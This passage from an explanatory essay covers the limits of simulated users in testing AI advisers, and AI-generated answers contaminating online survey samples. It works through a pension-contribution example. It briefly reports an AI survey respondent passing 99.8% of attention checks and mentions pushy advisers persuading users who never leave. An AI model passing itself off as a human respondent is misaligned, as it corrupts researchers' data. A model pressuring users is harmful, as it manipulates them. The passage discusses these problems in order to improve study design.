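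Predicting individuals seems harder. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) built a persona for each human participant and showed the model exactly what that person had seen, but the models were not good at reproducing how people's beliefs changed. Simulated users may also be too patient, and a user who never leaves gives a pushy adviser unlimited chances to persuade them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a paper on this problem called "Simulated customers never walk away".

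Some researchers try to fix such problems by making simulated people more biased. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions work that scores them on eight classic experiments, including the disease problem, and adjusts them towards a target level of bias. Such a simulated user responds to an adviser's framing because somebody built it to, so its response isn't evidence that people would do the same. Agreement between models doesn't help much either. In the shopping test, a second model made the same choice as the first in all 120 cases, and the paper accepts that this doesn't validate the simulation against human shoppers.

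*UnexpectedParrots* proposes using simulated participants more modestly, to pilot a study before people take it. A pilot with fifty of them might well have revealed that misplaced "NOT".

### AI answers in online samples

Testers who recruit people online can no longer be sure that the answers come from people. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and others estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model, though writing tasks make this especially tempting. Testers also can't count on standard attention checks to detect AI answers, because an AI survey respondent that Sean Westwood built in 2025 passed 99.8% of them.

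Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because AI answers end up in every group. Suppose AI respondents make up 20% of the pension sample and always answer 6%. The measured anchoring effect falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and the comparison needs about 2,450 respondents per group, assuming the spread of answers stays the same. If the AI respondents instead accept whatever the adviser recommends, here 15%, the average in the advice group rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15, or 9.4%. The advice would then seem to raise contributions by 3.4% of salary, when it raises people's contributions by only 2%.

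Unlike most researchers, a pension provider can get round this by running the test on employees it already knows and checking payroll a few months later to see what they actually paid in.
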